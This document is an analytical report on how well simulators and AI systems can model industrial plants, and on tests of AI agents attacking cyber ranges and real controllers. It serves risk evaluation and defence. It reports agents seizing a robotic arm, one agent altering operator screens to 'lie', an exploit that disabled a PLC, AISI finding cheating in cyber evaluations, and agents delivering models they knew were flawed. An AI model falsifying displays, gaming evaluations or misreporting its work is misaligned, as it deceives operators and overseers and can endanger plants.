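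Even the plant's staff can find that information hard to assemble. According to the IAEA, the documents come in many formats, and current versions, especially of paper design documents, are not always available. Someone also has to assess each later modification and copy it into the simulator. Under the 1980 draft, owners had to review control-room equipment once a year and finish the resulting updates before the next review. A change made just after one review could therefore be missing from the simulator for almost two years.

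Updating a simulator can introduce new errors. Changes that work separately may together make a model unstable or disrupt a neighbouring system that nobody tested. Training centres therefore rerun a fixed set of scenarios and compare the results with earlier ones. The IAEA warns that comparing only with the previous run can hide a slow drift, because each small difference looks acceptable.

A digital twin makes some of these discrepancies easier to find. In a thesis on power plants, Lassus wrote software that runs a simulator on sensor readings and compares the results with the real readings, which helps to show the effects of ageing. A growing difference may mean that a component is wearing out or a sensor has failed, but the comparison alone doesn't show which. It also covers only measured quantities.

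An attacker who stole a plant's own simulator would get years of the engineers' work, including settings and protections that a generic model lacks. The attacker would not need the control panels, since IAEA describes classroom versions that run a similar scope of model on ordinary screens. Plant owners therefore have as much reason to protect the simulator's files as they do to protect the plant's data historian. The stolen copy would become less accurate each time the plant was modified, and would contain any mistakes the owners had not yet found.

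Building an equivalent from stolen records is harder. In 2020 Cary and Cebul noted that no commercial modelling tool could simulate a plant from its historian alone. They thought this was probably because legitimate customers have the rest of the information and want more complete models, so the lack of a product was only weak evidence that the task is impossible. AI that writes simulators could make the task easier.

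### A reactor that does not exist

Security researchers also need plants to experiment on, but few owners of nuclear reactors will let them use one. Teams from several countries, working with the IAEA, so created a fictional nuclear power plant called Asherah. In *Development of the Asherah Nuclear Power Plant Simulator for Cyber Security Assessment*, Busquim e Silva, Shirvan and colleagues describe a reactor loosely modelled on Unit 1 at Three Mile Island. They required that the simulator contain no confidential data and reproduce no real facility, so that malicious users could not develop attacks or train on it.

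The simulator is still useful for studying how one fault leads to another. If someone tampers with the controller for the water level in a steam generator, the level changes first. This affects the steam pressure and the heat leaving the reactor. A second controller then reacts to the pressure, and the reactor may eventually shut down. The developers argued that these effects are very hard to work out without a simulator, even for someone who knows exactly what the tampered controller does.

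Much of Asherah is generic. Its turbine and generator follow typical curves for equipment of their size, and its valves follow standard industrial curves. The developers tuned the reactor core to a more detailed simulation instead of directly to plant measurements. They also used a different type of steam generator from the one at the real Unit 1. The real one holds less water, so it responds faster when the water supply changes. A user who treated Asherah as a copy of Unit 1 would therefore get the timing of the level fault wrong.

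The first version mostly covered normal operation. It had a simplified list of conditions that shut the reactor down, but it had no emergency safety systems and did not simulate what happens after a shutdown. It was therefore least informative about the events that determine whether an attack causes damage.

Defenders can often accept these gaps. IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security Incident Analysis at Nuclear Facilities* notes that researchers without the money or contacts to work with a real plant can still try new defences on Asherah's data. *Nuclear Cybersecurity Education* (Smith, Zerphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that five institutions are piloting a second version of Asherah. At Lancaster University, 122 students with no background in nuclear systems used it in a ten-week course, where they learned what normal operation looked like and then tested ways to detect attacks. A generic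 model can evidently teach newcomers a good deal about a type of plant in a few weeks.

### Real, emulated and rewritten controllers

A simulated process also needs controls. For distributed control systems, which coordinate the controllers across a whole plant, the IAEA compares three options: connecting the actual control equipment to the simulated process, emulating that equipment, or writing a new version of the control logic.

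Real equipment gives the closest match, but it is expensive and awkward to use in training because it is designed to run continuously, while instructors want to pause and rewind. Emulators are cheaper to license and easier to pause, but the IAEA says they need more testing to verify that they are correct. Rewriting the control logic requires detailed documents that the supplier may refuse to provide.

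An emulator that runs the right control program can still behave differently from the real PLC. A PLC works in a regular cycle, while an emulator on an ordinary computer may run slightly early or late. This hardly matters for a tank that takes an hour to heat up, but it could matter for a turbine. The version of the firmware, the PLC's built-in software, can matter too, because one version may accept a message that another rejects.

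A simulator can leave out wiring faults. Many real sensors send their readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a current of zero indicates a broken wire. Asherah can send the same readings over a computer network, without that wiring. Its users can add a PLC to generate the electrical signals, but they would have to add loose connections and electrical noise deliberately.

Surveys usually rank testbeds by their physical hardware. *Towards Flexible Security Testing of OT Devices* (2020) credits physical replicas with high accuracy in security tests. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* counts a virtual testbed as hybrid once it contains a single real industrial device. A real PLC connected to a crude boiler model would qualify, so the label is a poor guide to how well the testbed would predict a boiler's pressure.

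### What a generic model leaves unanswered

A generic model is most useful for learning how a type of process responds, but not how fast a particular tank or boiler responds. It could show which units in a large plant are likely to disturb one another, but it would miss a connection engineers added last year.

A simulator cannot show whether a tool would crash the controller unless it includes the right device or a very good emulator. Most process models have equations for the control logic but leave out the software that receives and checks messages.

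A generic model has the same limit in predicting damage as the calculations for the Idaho generator, which gave the stress but not what would break. A simulator may calculate a turbine's speed accurately but not represent a crack in one of its blades.

A generic model is probably most misleading about a plant's protections. It may look complete because it has the safety functions and settings typical of that type of plant, but an attacker could not tell from it that a particular site had lowered a limit after an accident or added a second sensor. The model may also include a protection that the site lacks, which would make a feasible attack look hopeless.

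Full-scope simulators are more useful for predicting what operators would notice, because they reproduce the alarms and displays. The 1980 draft also suggested including turbine noise. But a generic full-scope simulator has the wrong screens and alarm limits for most sites.

### When plants share the same equipment

Some plants, however, are much more standardized. Manufacturers sell the same packaged unit, such as a boiler or compressor mounted on a frame with its controls installed, to many customers. Electricity companies often reuse one substation design. Cary and Cebul stress how much plants differ, but they name pre-designed kits, such as swimming pool systems, as an exception. For a packaged unit, the manufacturer's design figures and default settings could fill many of the gaps in a generic model.

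The market for controls is concentrated too. Cary and Cebul cite an estimate that ten companies held 67 per cent of the global factory automation market in 2019. The safety device that Triton attacked was in use at 18,000 other sites, though they add that attackers could not have moved the malware to those sites without modifying it. When sites share a controller, attackers can more easily find out in advance whether an attack will crash it, but the same controller may protect a boiler at one site and a chemical reactor at another.

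After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC estimated how many simulators would be needed if every American nuclear site had its own, assuming that sufficiently similar reactors at one site could share. Its figures imply about 78 simulators for 134 reactors, including simulators already in place or not worth building. Reactors that share a simulator aren't necessarily identical, and the IAEA notes that a simulator serving several units may need a separate version of the control software for each.

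Engineers also have standard models of how power plants behave on an electricity grid, but MathWorks, which sells simulation software, says these models still have to be calibrated against field measurements. Two substations of the same design can have different protective relay settings, because fault currents depend on the lines around each substation.

The counter-argument is therefore strongest for new equipment with its factory settings, and weaker for a large plant that engineers have modified for thirty years. An assessor can ask how much of a unit's behaviour someone could learn from the manufacturer's manual, and which protections the site has added or changed since delivery. Standard equipment is easier to simulate but also easier to buy, so standardisation does not by itself favour simulation over a physical replica.

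## Tests of whether AI can build models of industrial processes

Much of the cost of a plant-specific model is the time engineers spend reading the documents, connecting the units, choosing the equations and checking the result. Researchers have recently tested how much of this work AI can do for ordinary engineering.

### A food factory's documents

*FacProcessTwin* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a "process twin", a live diagram of a production line. The system reads the plant's written procedures, draws the steps in order and attaches each live sensor reading to the step it belongs to. When two readings could fit the same step, it asks an operator.

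The researchers tested the system on the documents of one mid-sized Australian food manufacturer, which described 16 production flows for chilled, frozen and long-life products. It found 214 of the 225 steps and added 10 that did not belong. It put the steps in exactly the right order in 8 of the 16 flows. Building a twin took about 5 minutes, compared with 32 by hand, though the manual figure comes from a single person.

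Attaching the readings caused more problems. The system attached all 92 that the twins needed, but also 32 from a second cooker that these flows did not use, because the document did not specify which cooker each flow ran on. In 20 other cases, two readings seemed to fit the same step. The full system referred all 20 to an operator, so it could not get them wrong. A version that had to decide alone, as an intruder working from stolen procedures would, got 15 wrong, including temperature readings for a sterilisation step that is critical to food safety. The flows share equipment, so these were probably not 20 independent tests.

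FacProcessTwin models process steps but not physical dynamics. Its diagram shows that cooking comes before sterilisation and displays the current temperature, but it has no equation for how that temperature would change if the heating failed, so nobody could rehearse an attack on it. For the heated tank, it might draw "fill, heat, drain" and attach the thermometer to the middle step. This automates one part of process comprehension, matching labels to equipment, which was among the slowest jobs for Green's team on the two-tank testbed.

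The 32 surplus readings came from a gap in the document, and such gaps would cause problems for other methods too. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) lists dependence on precise digital descriptions as one limit of combining AI with digital twins.

### Drawings

Piping and instrumentation diagrams show which units a plant has and how they connect. Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on two of these diagrams, one of a nitrogen plant and a larger one of a plant that removes sulphur from flue gas. Working in one step, the model identified 86 per cent of the labels on the nitrogen plant diagram but only 56 per cent of the connections.

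The model did better when the researchers split the work between two copies of it. The first read the labels on the drawing. The second, which never saw the drawing, worked out the connections from the labels, a short description of the process and some general rules of plant design. Together they found practically all the labels on both diagrams, 81 per cent of the connections on the smaller one and 74 per cent on the larger. Without the design rules, the second copy found only 50 and 38 per cent of the connections.

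The improvement therefore came largely from knowledge of how such plants are usually built. That knowledge helps with an ordinary drawing, but a model that relies on it will tend to miss a bypass that engineers added after an accident, and may insert a standard connection that the plant lacks. The average score understates how much both errors would matter to an attacker.

Gemini 3.0 Pro is no longer a leading model, and newer ones do well on other kinds of drawing. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six kinds of computer-generated diagram, including circuits and networks. GPT-5.6 scored 97 per cent for finding the items in a diagram and 81 per cent for finding the connections. The researchers also trained a much smaller model for the task, which scored 92 per cent on connections. In *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the best of seven models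 scored over 93 per cent on questions about bridge and tunnel drawings, but only 48 per cent when it had to produce a new sheet with recalculated values. These results make it likely that current models would beat Zhu's figures, but they don't show by how much, because neither test includes piping diagrams.

### Simulations that run but are wrong

Modelica is a language for describing physical systems as equations, which software solves to simulate them. *ModiGen* (2025) introduced an early test of AI-written Modelica when there was no generally accepted benchmark. The test consisted of 126 library components, and later tests covered whole systems.

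Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, asked ten models to write code that turns a description of a fluid system into a simulation. They compared the simulated flows and pressures with a reference, and counted a component as correct if its average error was at most 5 per cent of its normal variation. The best results came from Kimi K2.5 working as an agent, which could use tools and revise its work over many steps. It could check whether its code ran, but not whether the physics was right. On water networks, 94 per cent of its programs ran, but on average 37.5 per cent of the components behaved correctly, and this figure varied greatly between runs. In the modelling language Modelica, 92 per cent of its programs ran, but no component behaved correctly.

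Stürmer and colleagues' conclusion that language models cannot inherently reason about physical laws is too strong, given a test published a month later. *Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) set 232 Modelica tasks. In 50 of them, an agent had to build a model from an engineering brief and meet behavioural criteria it could not see. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 32 of the 50 with Wang's own agent software and 26 with Anthropic's Claude Code.

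On the 38 hardest of these tasks, Claude Code delivered 21 models that ran but behaved wrongly, compared with four for Wang's software. Wang's software makes the agent keep a list of requirements and retest them whenever the model changes. This may explain the difference, but Wang ran each task only once and compared whole systems, so the effect of the list alone is unknown.

Chemical engineers use flowsheet simulators, which calculate how materials and heat move between a plant's units. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) connected an agent to a commercial simulator and found that the agent oversimplified and made calculation errors, so an expert still had to supervise it. *Context is all you need* (2026) gave several agents the simulator's results and error messages so they could repair their own models.

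In *CRAFTS*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a more specialised system on 82 requests for flowsheet models. For 91.5 per cent of the requests, it produced a model that passed all its checks, well ahead of three general models in the same workflow. However, it had trained on other requests from the same collection, and it scored only 78 per cent for matching the reference connections, so a flowsheet can solve without errors and still describe a different plant.

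Stürmer and colleagues cite an earlier system, SimuGen, that reproduced a curated test set of models with high accuracy in Simulink, a widely used commercial simulation tool. Wang lists newer Simulink tests, including one based on 38 requirements for car software.

Errors like these are easy to miss. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) had agents simulate how products queue and move through a factory, which involves no heat or pressure. The researchers planted 45 defects in models, and a check that each model could be built and run caught only four. The agents' models of a whole plant looked consistent, but their results differed by about 5 per cent for reasons that nobody could see in the models.

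### Models fitted to measurements

Fitting a model to recorded data, known as system identification, is closer to what an intruder with stolen data from a plant's historian would do. *ASIA* (2026) let an agent carry out all of system identification on standard benchmarks, including the flight of a very small drone. *ASIA* acknowledges that information from the test data may have leaked into the agent's choices.

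In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave 16 AI models short descriptions and noisy measurements of four simulated devices, such as a motor with a flywheel, and of one real switching magnet. The agents had to assemble a Modelica model of each device from library parts and fit it to the measurements. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol matched the simulated devices to within roughly the measurement noise in every run, while seven AI models never did. Most combinations of AI model and task had only three to five runs, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent.

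One delivered model represented a battery-powered motor driving a load. It matched all the measurements it came with and five further experiments the agent had never seen. But in the first experiment, the simulated motor drew 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is impossible. The agent had separately fitted two numbers that must be equal under the laws of physics, and errors in the battery's voltage and resistance hid the mistake. Using the model to estimate the battery's power would have given barely half the true figure.

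The measurements also did not determine the motor's structure. Accepted models used at least 13 different arrangements of parts and two different physical explanations for how the motor lost energy. Models that agreed within the measured range could still differ outside it.

The agents were poor judges of their own work. In 48 runs on the simulated devices, the agent's model followed the building rules but failed on behaviour. In 40 of those runs, the model already missed the accuracy threshold on the data used to fit it. In about half of those 40, the agent mentioned the discrepancy in its report but delivered the model anyway. More models passed when the researchers stated the threshold in the task, so some of these failures may be easy to correct.

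In *ASPIRE*, Derner, Kubalík and Babuška (2026) tested the newer GPT-6.1 Sol on measurements from a mobile robot, a rotating device with friction and a laboratory fermenter. All 30 runs produced valid models. Each run cost about $1 to $3.40 and took at most 40 minutes.

For the fermenter, the agent had to predict air pressure from the air supply and the position of the outlet valve. It received a description of the equipment in five runs and only unlabelled columns of numbers in another five. The typical error on hidden test data was almost the same, at 0.0232 bar with the description and 0.0225 bar without it.

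All five models built with the description were balances of the gas entering and leaving the vessel, with about six fitted numbers on average, while all five built without it were polynomials with an average of 19. As with the draining tank, the physics-based models are more likely to stay accurate outside the recorded range, so the accuracy scores understate the value of documents to someone predicting unusual conditions.

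| Published in 2026 | Test | AI model | Result | Was physical behaviour scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Pulse and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95% for recovering process steps | No |
| July | Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 74% and 81% of connections | No |
| July | Stürmer and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 agent | 37.5% of water components correct, none in Modelica | Yes |
| August | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55%, 45% and 28% of requests completed | Only basic checks |
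| August | Wang | Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 32 and 35 of 50 models built from a brief | Yes |
| October | Frochte and Schmidt | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | All four simulated devices in every run | Yes |
| November | Derner and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 30 valid models in 30 runs | Yes |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend, but it does show that by late 2026 the best models could cheaply fit a small physical system. However, the fermenter model tracks only one changing quantity, while the SWaT testbed has 42 sensors and actuators. None of the devices in the last two rows has a plant's interacting control loops or safety systems.

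### What an attacker would need from a model

None of these studies was designed to measure whether a model would help an attacker. An evaluation designed for that purpose would have to score some things that matter less in everyday engineering.

The most obvious test is whether a model can predict what happens outside a plant's normal operating range. Participants would receive records of normal operation and answer questions about conditions the records do not cover. Evaluators should score those answers separately from answers about normal conditions. Otherwise, if 90 of 100 questions concern normal conditions, a model could get only those right, score 90 per cent and still be useless for predicting damage.

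Protections need a separate score for a similar reason. Suppose a plant has 20 automatic cut-offs, 16 with standard settings and four that engineers have changed. A model that assumes standard settings everywhere gets 80 per cent right but misses all four site-specific changes. Evaluators should report the two groups separately and include in the test a few protections that similar plants usually have but this one lacks.

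An attacker also needs to know when a prediction is unreliable. The evaluators can ask for a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. If the true value is *y*, a standard score is

$$S = (u-l) + 20\,\max(l-y,\,0) + 20\,\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. The first term penalises a wide range, and the other two penalise a range that misses the truth. If the heater in the full tank sticks on, the water takes about 100 minutes to reach the cut-out. A range of 95 to 105 minutes scores 10, and a range of 20 to 300 scores 280. Someone who thought the tank was half full and gave a range of 45 to 55 would score 910. Over many questions, the best strategy is to give an honest range.

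Finally, the evaluation should vary the documents. One group could receive a complete set, another a set without the list of safety settings, and a third a set with an outdated list. In some cases the historian should contain a clue to the error, such as an old shutdown at a lower temperature than the list gives. In cases without a clue, no method can recover the true setting, so the AI system should give a wide range, and a narrow one should be treated as a guess even if it is right.

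### A fictional plant with a hidden simulator

Engineers could base such a test on an invented plant rather than a real one. They would write a detailed simulator of the plant, keep the simulator secret, and use it to produce several months of records from normal running. They would also write the manuals, drawings and alarm lists that such a plant would have. The fictional Asherah reactor is a useful precedent.

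Participants would build their model from this material and hand it over before seeing any questions. Each question would describe an ordinary fault, such as a pump stopping, and ask how certain readings would change over the next hour and which protections would act. The evaluators would then run the same fault once on the hidden simulator and compare the results with the predictions. The test would therefore include a prediction fixed in advance, which the Singapore experiments lacked.

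The score would depend only on how close the predictions were. The evaluators would never ask anyone to find a fault that causes damage, and the simulator would not need to calculate damage. The material would also leave out controller software, network details and passwords.

Planning an attack takes more than prediction, because the attacker must also search for a harmful change. Chen's team automated that search once it had a model and live readings, so a reliable model is probably the harder part to obtain. A prediction score would not measure whether a tool crashes a controller or whether an operator notices a strange noise.

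A second version of the test could allow a few experiments on the hidden plant. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests agents in a similar way on 200 simulated chemical reactions. The agent chooses experiments over up to five rounds to work out a hidden mechanism. Comparing results with and without experiments would show how much an attacker loses by preparing away from the plant.

The AI scores would mean little without human scores to compare them with. At least four groups should attempt the same task in the same time: process engineers without AI, process engineers with AI, security specialists with AI but no training in process engineering, and AI alone. If experienced engineers also fail, the records probably lack the necessary information and a better AI model may not help. If the security specialists with AI match the engineers, AI has removed a barrier that used to protect plants. Each human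 group needs enough people to show how much results normally vary between individuals, which FacProcessTwin's manual figure can't show because it came from one person.

The comparison should also include two very simple predictions, one that assumes nothing changes and one from a generic model with typical settings. An AI system that cannot beat the generic model has learned nothing useful about this plant from its records and documents.

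Evaluators must also test their own scoring. Wang checked that a known correct answer passed each model-building and tuning task, and that runnable but deliberately wrong answers failed. Derner and colleagues kept the test data out of the agent's reach and afterwards searched its files for copied values. They found 16 matches, all coincidences or numbers from the training and validation data. The motor model that created energy passed every comparison with measurements, so evaluators should also check that models conserve energy and mass.

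Publishing a test in full would let AI developers train on it and would give anyone a ready-made exercise in predicting how plants fail. Wang keeps the full tasks and scoring files private, and suggests controlled access for researchers or a service that scores submissions without revealing the answers. Developers of a test relevant to attacks could publish its method, average scores and uncertainty, and share details only with plant owners, equipment makers and governments. Outsiders could not then check the results, so an independent group should have access to the simulator and rerun a sample.

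Even then, a higher score would not be bad news in itself, because models that predict faults accurately also help engineers design better protections. The evaluation can estimate how much easier the modelling has become, but not whether attackers or engineers will benefit more.

### Memory and realism

An AI model tested on a well-known plant may rely on memory. The Tennessee Eastman process, the vinyl acetate plant and SWaT appear in many publications, so the AI may have seen their equations or data in training. Of Wang's 232 tasks, 140 derive directly from public models. Wang changed the faults, briefs and targets so that copying the original would not be enough to pass, but acknowledged that earlier exposure could still help.

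Frochte and Schmidt distinguish knowing textbook physics from remembering a published example. Knowledge of physics is part of an AI system's ability, and it would help an attacker too. To limit the effect of memory, they avoided public examples and varied the names and descriptions. Evaluators could go further by testing the system on two versions of a fictional plant, one close to a public benchmark and the other with a different layout and settings but similar difficulty. A much higher score on the familiar version would suggest that the system was remembering the benchmark.

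A fictional plant is probably easier to model than a real one. Its designers take its equations from the same textbooks the AI system learned from, so the system may guess the right form of equation more often than it would for worn equipment. Its documents will also tend to agree with one another unless someone deliberately adds mistakes. Evaluators can add drifting sensors, mislabelled valves and unrecorded repairs, but they can only add problems they have thought of.

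The bias could also go the other way. A real company may have decades of maintenance reports, emails and contractors' files, whereas a fictional one has only what its inventors had time to write. An AI system that can read all of a real company's files might find facts that it could not have found in the test.

A physical rig would help to measure the gap between AI systems' performance on simulated and real equipment. A few water tanks with pumps, heaters and cut-offs could supply real measurements, including some from safe conditions outside the rig's normal range. If the AI systems did well on the simulated plant and much worse on the rig, the evaluators would know that the simulated test overstated their ability. The rig would still be much simpler than a refinery.

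Evaluators would need several plants, because results from one could depend on a lucky guess about its layout, and each plant becomes less useful as more participants see its documents. Evaluators would also have to repeat the test as new AI models appear, and keep at least one plant in reserve that no AI system has encountered.

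## Tests of AI agents on industrial ranges and real controllers

Several laboratories have let AI agents act on real or simulated industrial equipment, rather than only asking them to model a plant. The results are easy to misread because an agent can take control of equipment without understanding the process. An agent that breaks into the food factory's network and switches on the tank's heater has shown that it can gain access and control. To show that it understands the process, it would also have to predict that the water will take about 100 minutes to reach 85 °C and that the cut-out will then stop the heater.

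Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) similarly divides the few real attackers who reach machinery by whether they understood it well enough to break it. A laboratory can test an agent's access and control by checking what the agent did, but to test comprehension it must also record what the agent expected to happen.

### Cooling Tower

Many tests of AI hacking consist of separate puzzles. In Dragos' 2025 industrial security contest, a fully automated system solved 32 of 34 puzzles and held first place for about an hour, according to *Dragos OT CTF 2025*, a page by Alias Robotics, which entered the system. But each puzzle tests one skill, while a real intrusion can take dozens of linked steps across many machines.

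The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore also tests AI models on ranges. One of these, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and the ordinary IT systems an intruder also has to deal with. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried Cooling Tower in April 2026. The model had just become the first to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT part. AISI sensibly warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT, since failing in the IT part does not test that skill.

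A month later, a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's announcement, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that no other model had ever passed it. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

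This is good evidence that an agent can get from IT systems into a simulated control system and achieve a goal there. It is much weaker evidence of process comprehension, because the agent could use trial and error on the same system it had to attack, much as the program by Chen's team did on the Singapore testbeds. AISI's ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so the agent lost only time when an attempt failed.

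An agent can also succeed on a range in ways that would not work at a plant. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. No public evidence suggests that the three Cooling Tower successes involved cheating, but the risk is greater on an industrial range than on an office one because the industrial process exists only as numbers in a program. An agent that edited the simulated temperature directly would appear to have overheated the plant without learning how to overheat a real one.

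The May result seems to be the latest for Cooling Tower, although models have improved a great deal since then. None of the posts AISI listed between May and late October mentions the range in its title or summary. In July, AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also applies to industrial ranges, downloadable models would match the May result between September and December 2026.

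### A harder network with no plant behind it

AISI's most striking recent result comes from a range called Zero Energy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, the range does not simulate a power station. Experts spent five months building it, followed good security practice and did not deliberately leave a way in.

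AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models broke the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

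Even so, 12 successes in 12 attempts is a much stronger result than 3 in 10. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The result suggests that the IT in front of a plant's controls, which stopped Mythos Preview in April, is now much less of a barrier to the best models. Owners who rely on the office network to keep intruders out therefore have more reason to worry. The result provides no evidence about what those models would do once they reached the controls, including whether the difficulty of the process would stop them.

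### A known attack on a model water plant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used AI to re-enact attacks, which is slow to do by hand. Defenders re-enact an attack to find out whether they would notice it, then repeat it after improving their defences to see whether the changes helped.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL's researchers built software that lets Claude turn a plain-language request into a long series of actions on a network. They tested it on a model water treatment plant that PNNL operates for CISA. The model combines computers with a representation of the physical process. PNNL estimated that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks.

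The system is called ALOHA. According to AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, it works with Caldera, MITRE's free program for rehearsing attacks and defences, and the researchers hope to release ALOHA publicly too.

Both figures, three hours and several weeks, come from PNNL, and the comparison is an estimate, not a timed test of Claude against a team of people. But the model was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, which is far behind current models, so the time saved is probably greater now.

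This reduces the work of carrying out an attack rather than of devising one. When researchers ask an agent to reproduce a particular attack, somebody has already worked out which equipment to interfere with and why that would matter. The agent can reproduce the attack without working out why it harms the plant. Anthropic's main example of Claude's resourcefulness also concerned ordinary computing. When one of the researchers' tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude detected the failure and used another known method.

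Someone who already has a good replica or simulation of a plant could use a system like PNNL's to rehearse many more variations in a week, which would make the copy more useful. The agent would not make the copy more accurate, and it would repeat the copy's mistakes faster.

### A robotic arm in Virginia

The consulting firm Booz Allen had AI models attack real industrial equipment at its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The laboratory represented a manufacturing plant and had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that the models met all eight of the firm's objectives. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

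One run went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, gives the same figure and says the laboratory was isolated from outside networks. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer might. Their advantage was speed, since one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

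Booz Allen told the models which network addresses were in bounds but gave them no engineering documents or advice about OT. Using only network traffic, one model identified a protective relay, recognised that it mattered for safety and proposed a way to take it over.

This is the best sign of understanding in any of these tests, but it shows only textbook knowledge of what protective relays do, which is trip breakers. To use that knowledge for damage, the model would also have needed information about what this relay protected, at what current it would trip and what other equipment would act if it didn't. Moving the robotic arm didn't require such information either, because the arm goes where its controller sends it. There was no tank that would take time to fill and no second control loop to cancel the change.

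Booz Allen's rules also required the models to get a person's approval before taking any physical action. That was prudent, but it means the test did not measure whether a model acting alone would have chosen a sensible one.

One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The agent discovered the motor problem by trying the command on the real equipment. A simulation without that setting would have shown the motor starting, and generic models tend to omit such site-specific details.

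Another model tried to change what the control-room screens displayed but edited the wrong version. When the screens did not change, it looked for the reason and succeeded on a later attempt. It noted that it could command the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. This shows that an agent can falsify a display, as Stuxnet's makers did, but not that an operator would have believed it. The mistaken edit did not hurt the agent's chances in the laboratory, but in a plant, someone reviewing changes to the operator screens might have noticed it.

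Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result, because moving a robotic arm helps advertise its security services. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed OT security assessments and over 200 qualified specialists, and its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* promotes a testbed platform that combines emulated and real hardware. This interest is a reason to be careful about how typical the laboratory's passwords and defences were, since the firm chose them as well as the objectives, but it is no reason to doubt that the arm moved.

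An earlier Booz Allen test shows how much such results depend on the set-up. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026), Constantin reports that at first only Claude Mythos finished breaking into a live network, but the other models caught up when cheap software guided them. A table of which models can attack a plant may therefore be out of date as soon as someone writes better software to guide them.

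### The controller that stopped working

In September 2026, the security company Forescout ran a narrower test that is more informative about the need for real hardware. Its researchers had written a program that exploited a known flaw in one PLC made by the German company WAGO. They tested whether Claude could adapt it to a similar WAGO PLC. They gave Claude the original program, a copy of the second PLC's built-in software and the second PLC itself, connected and running.

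Claude succeeded with a lot of help from the researchers, who steered it away from dead ends, supplied technical context it lacked, and switched to a more capable version of Claude partway through. The final stage took 8 hours 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in AI usage fees. Forescout conceded that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. Because Forescout sells protection against such attacks, this admission makes the rest of its account more believable.

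The researchers then asked Claude to extend the program so that an attacker could keep control of the PLC. Claude tried increasingly complicated versions on the device, and one permanently disabled it.

The two devices were different models, although Cybersecurity Dive describes them as the same one. Assante and Lee wrote that attackers must test on "similar or identically configured" systems, which suggests that either would do. But in Forescout's test, a program that worked on one PLC needed days of changes before it worked on a closely related model. Testing on a similar device was not enough to find out whether a tool would crash the target.

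The live PLC was important to Claude's success. The way it crashed after each failed early attempt helped Claude and the researchers work out what had gone wrong. With only the documents and the built-in software, they would have had to guess whether each new version worked.

An emulator might have provided this feedback too. Forescout thought the work would have been easier if Claude had been able to look inside the PLC's memory while a program ran, which an emulator usually allows. Its user can also restart it after a failure. But an emulator may not reproduce the hardware's weak points. The attempt that ruined the PLC changed its permanent memory, and an emulator that treated all memory alike might have shown the program running normally. An attacker who trusted the emulator would then have disabled the target's controller instead of taking control of it.

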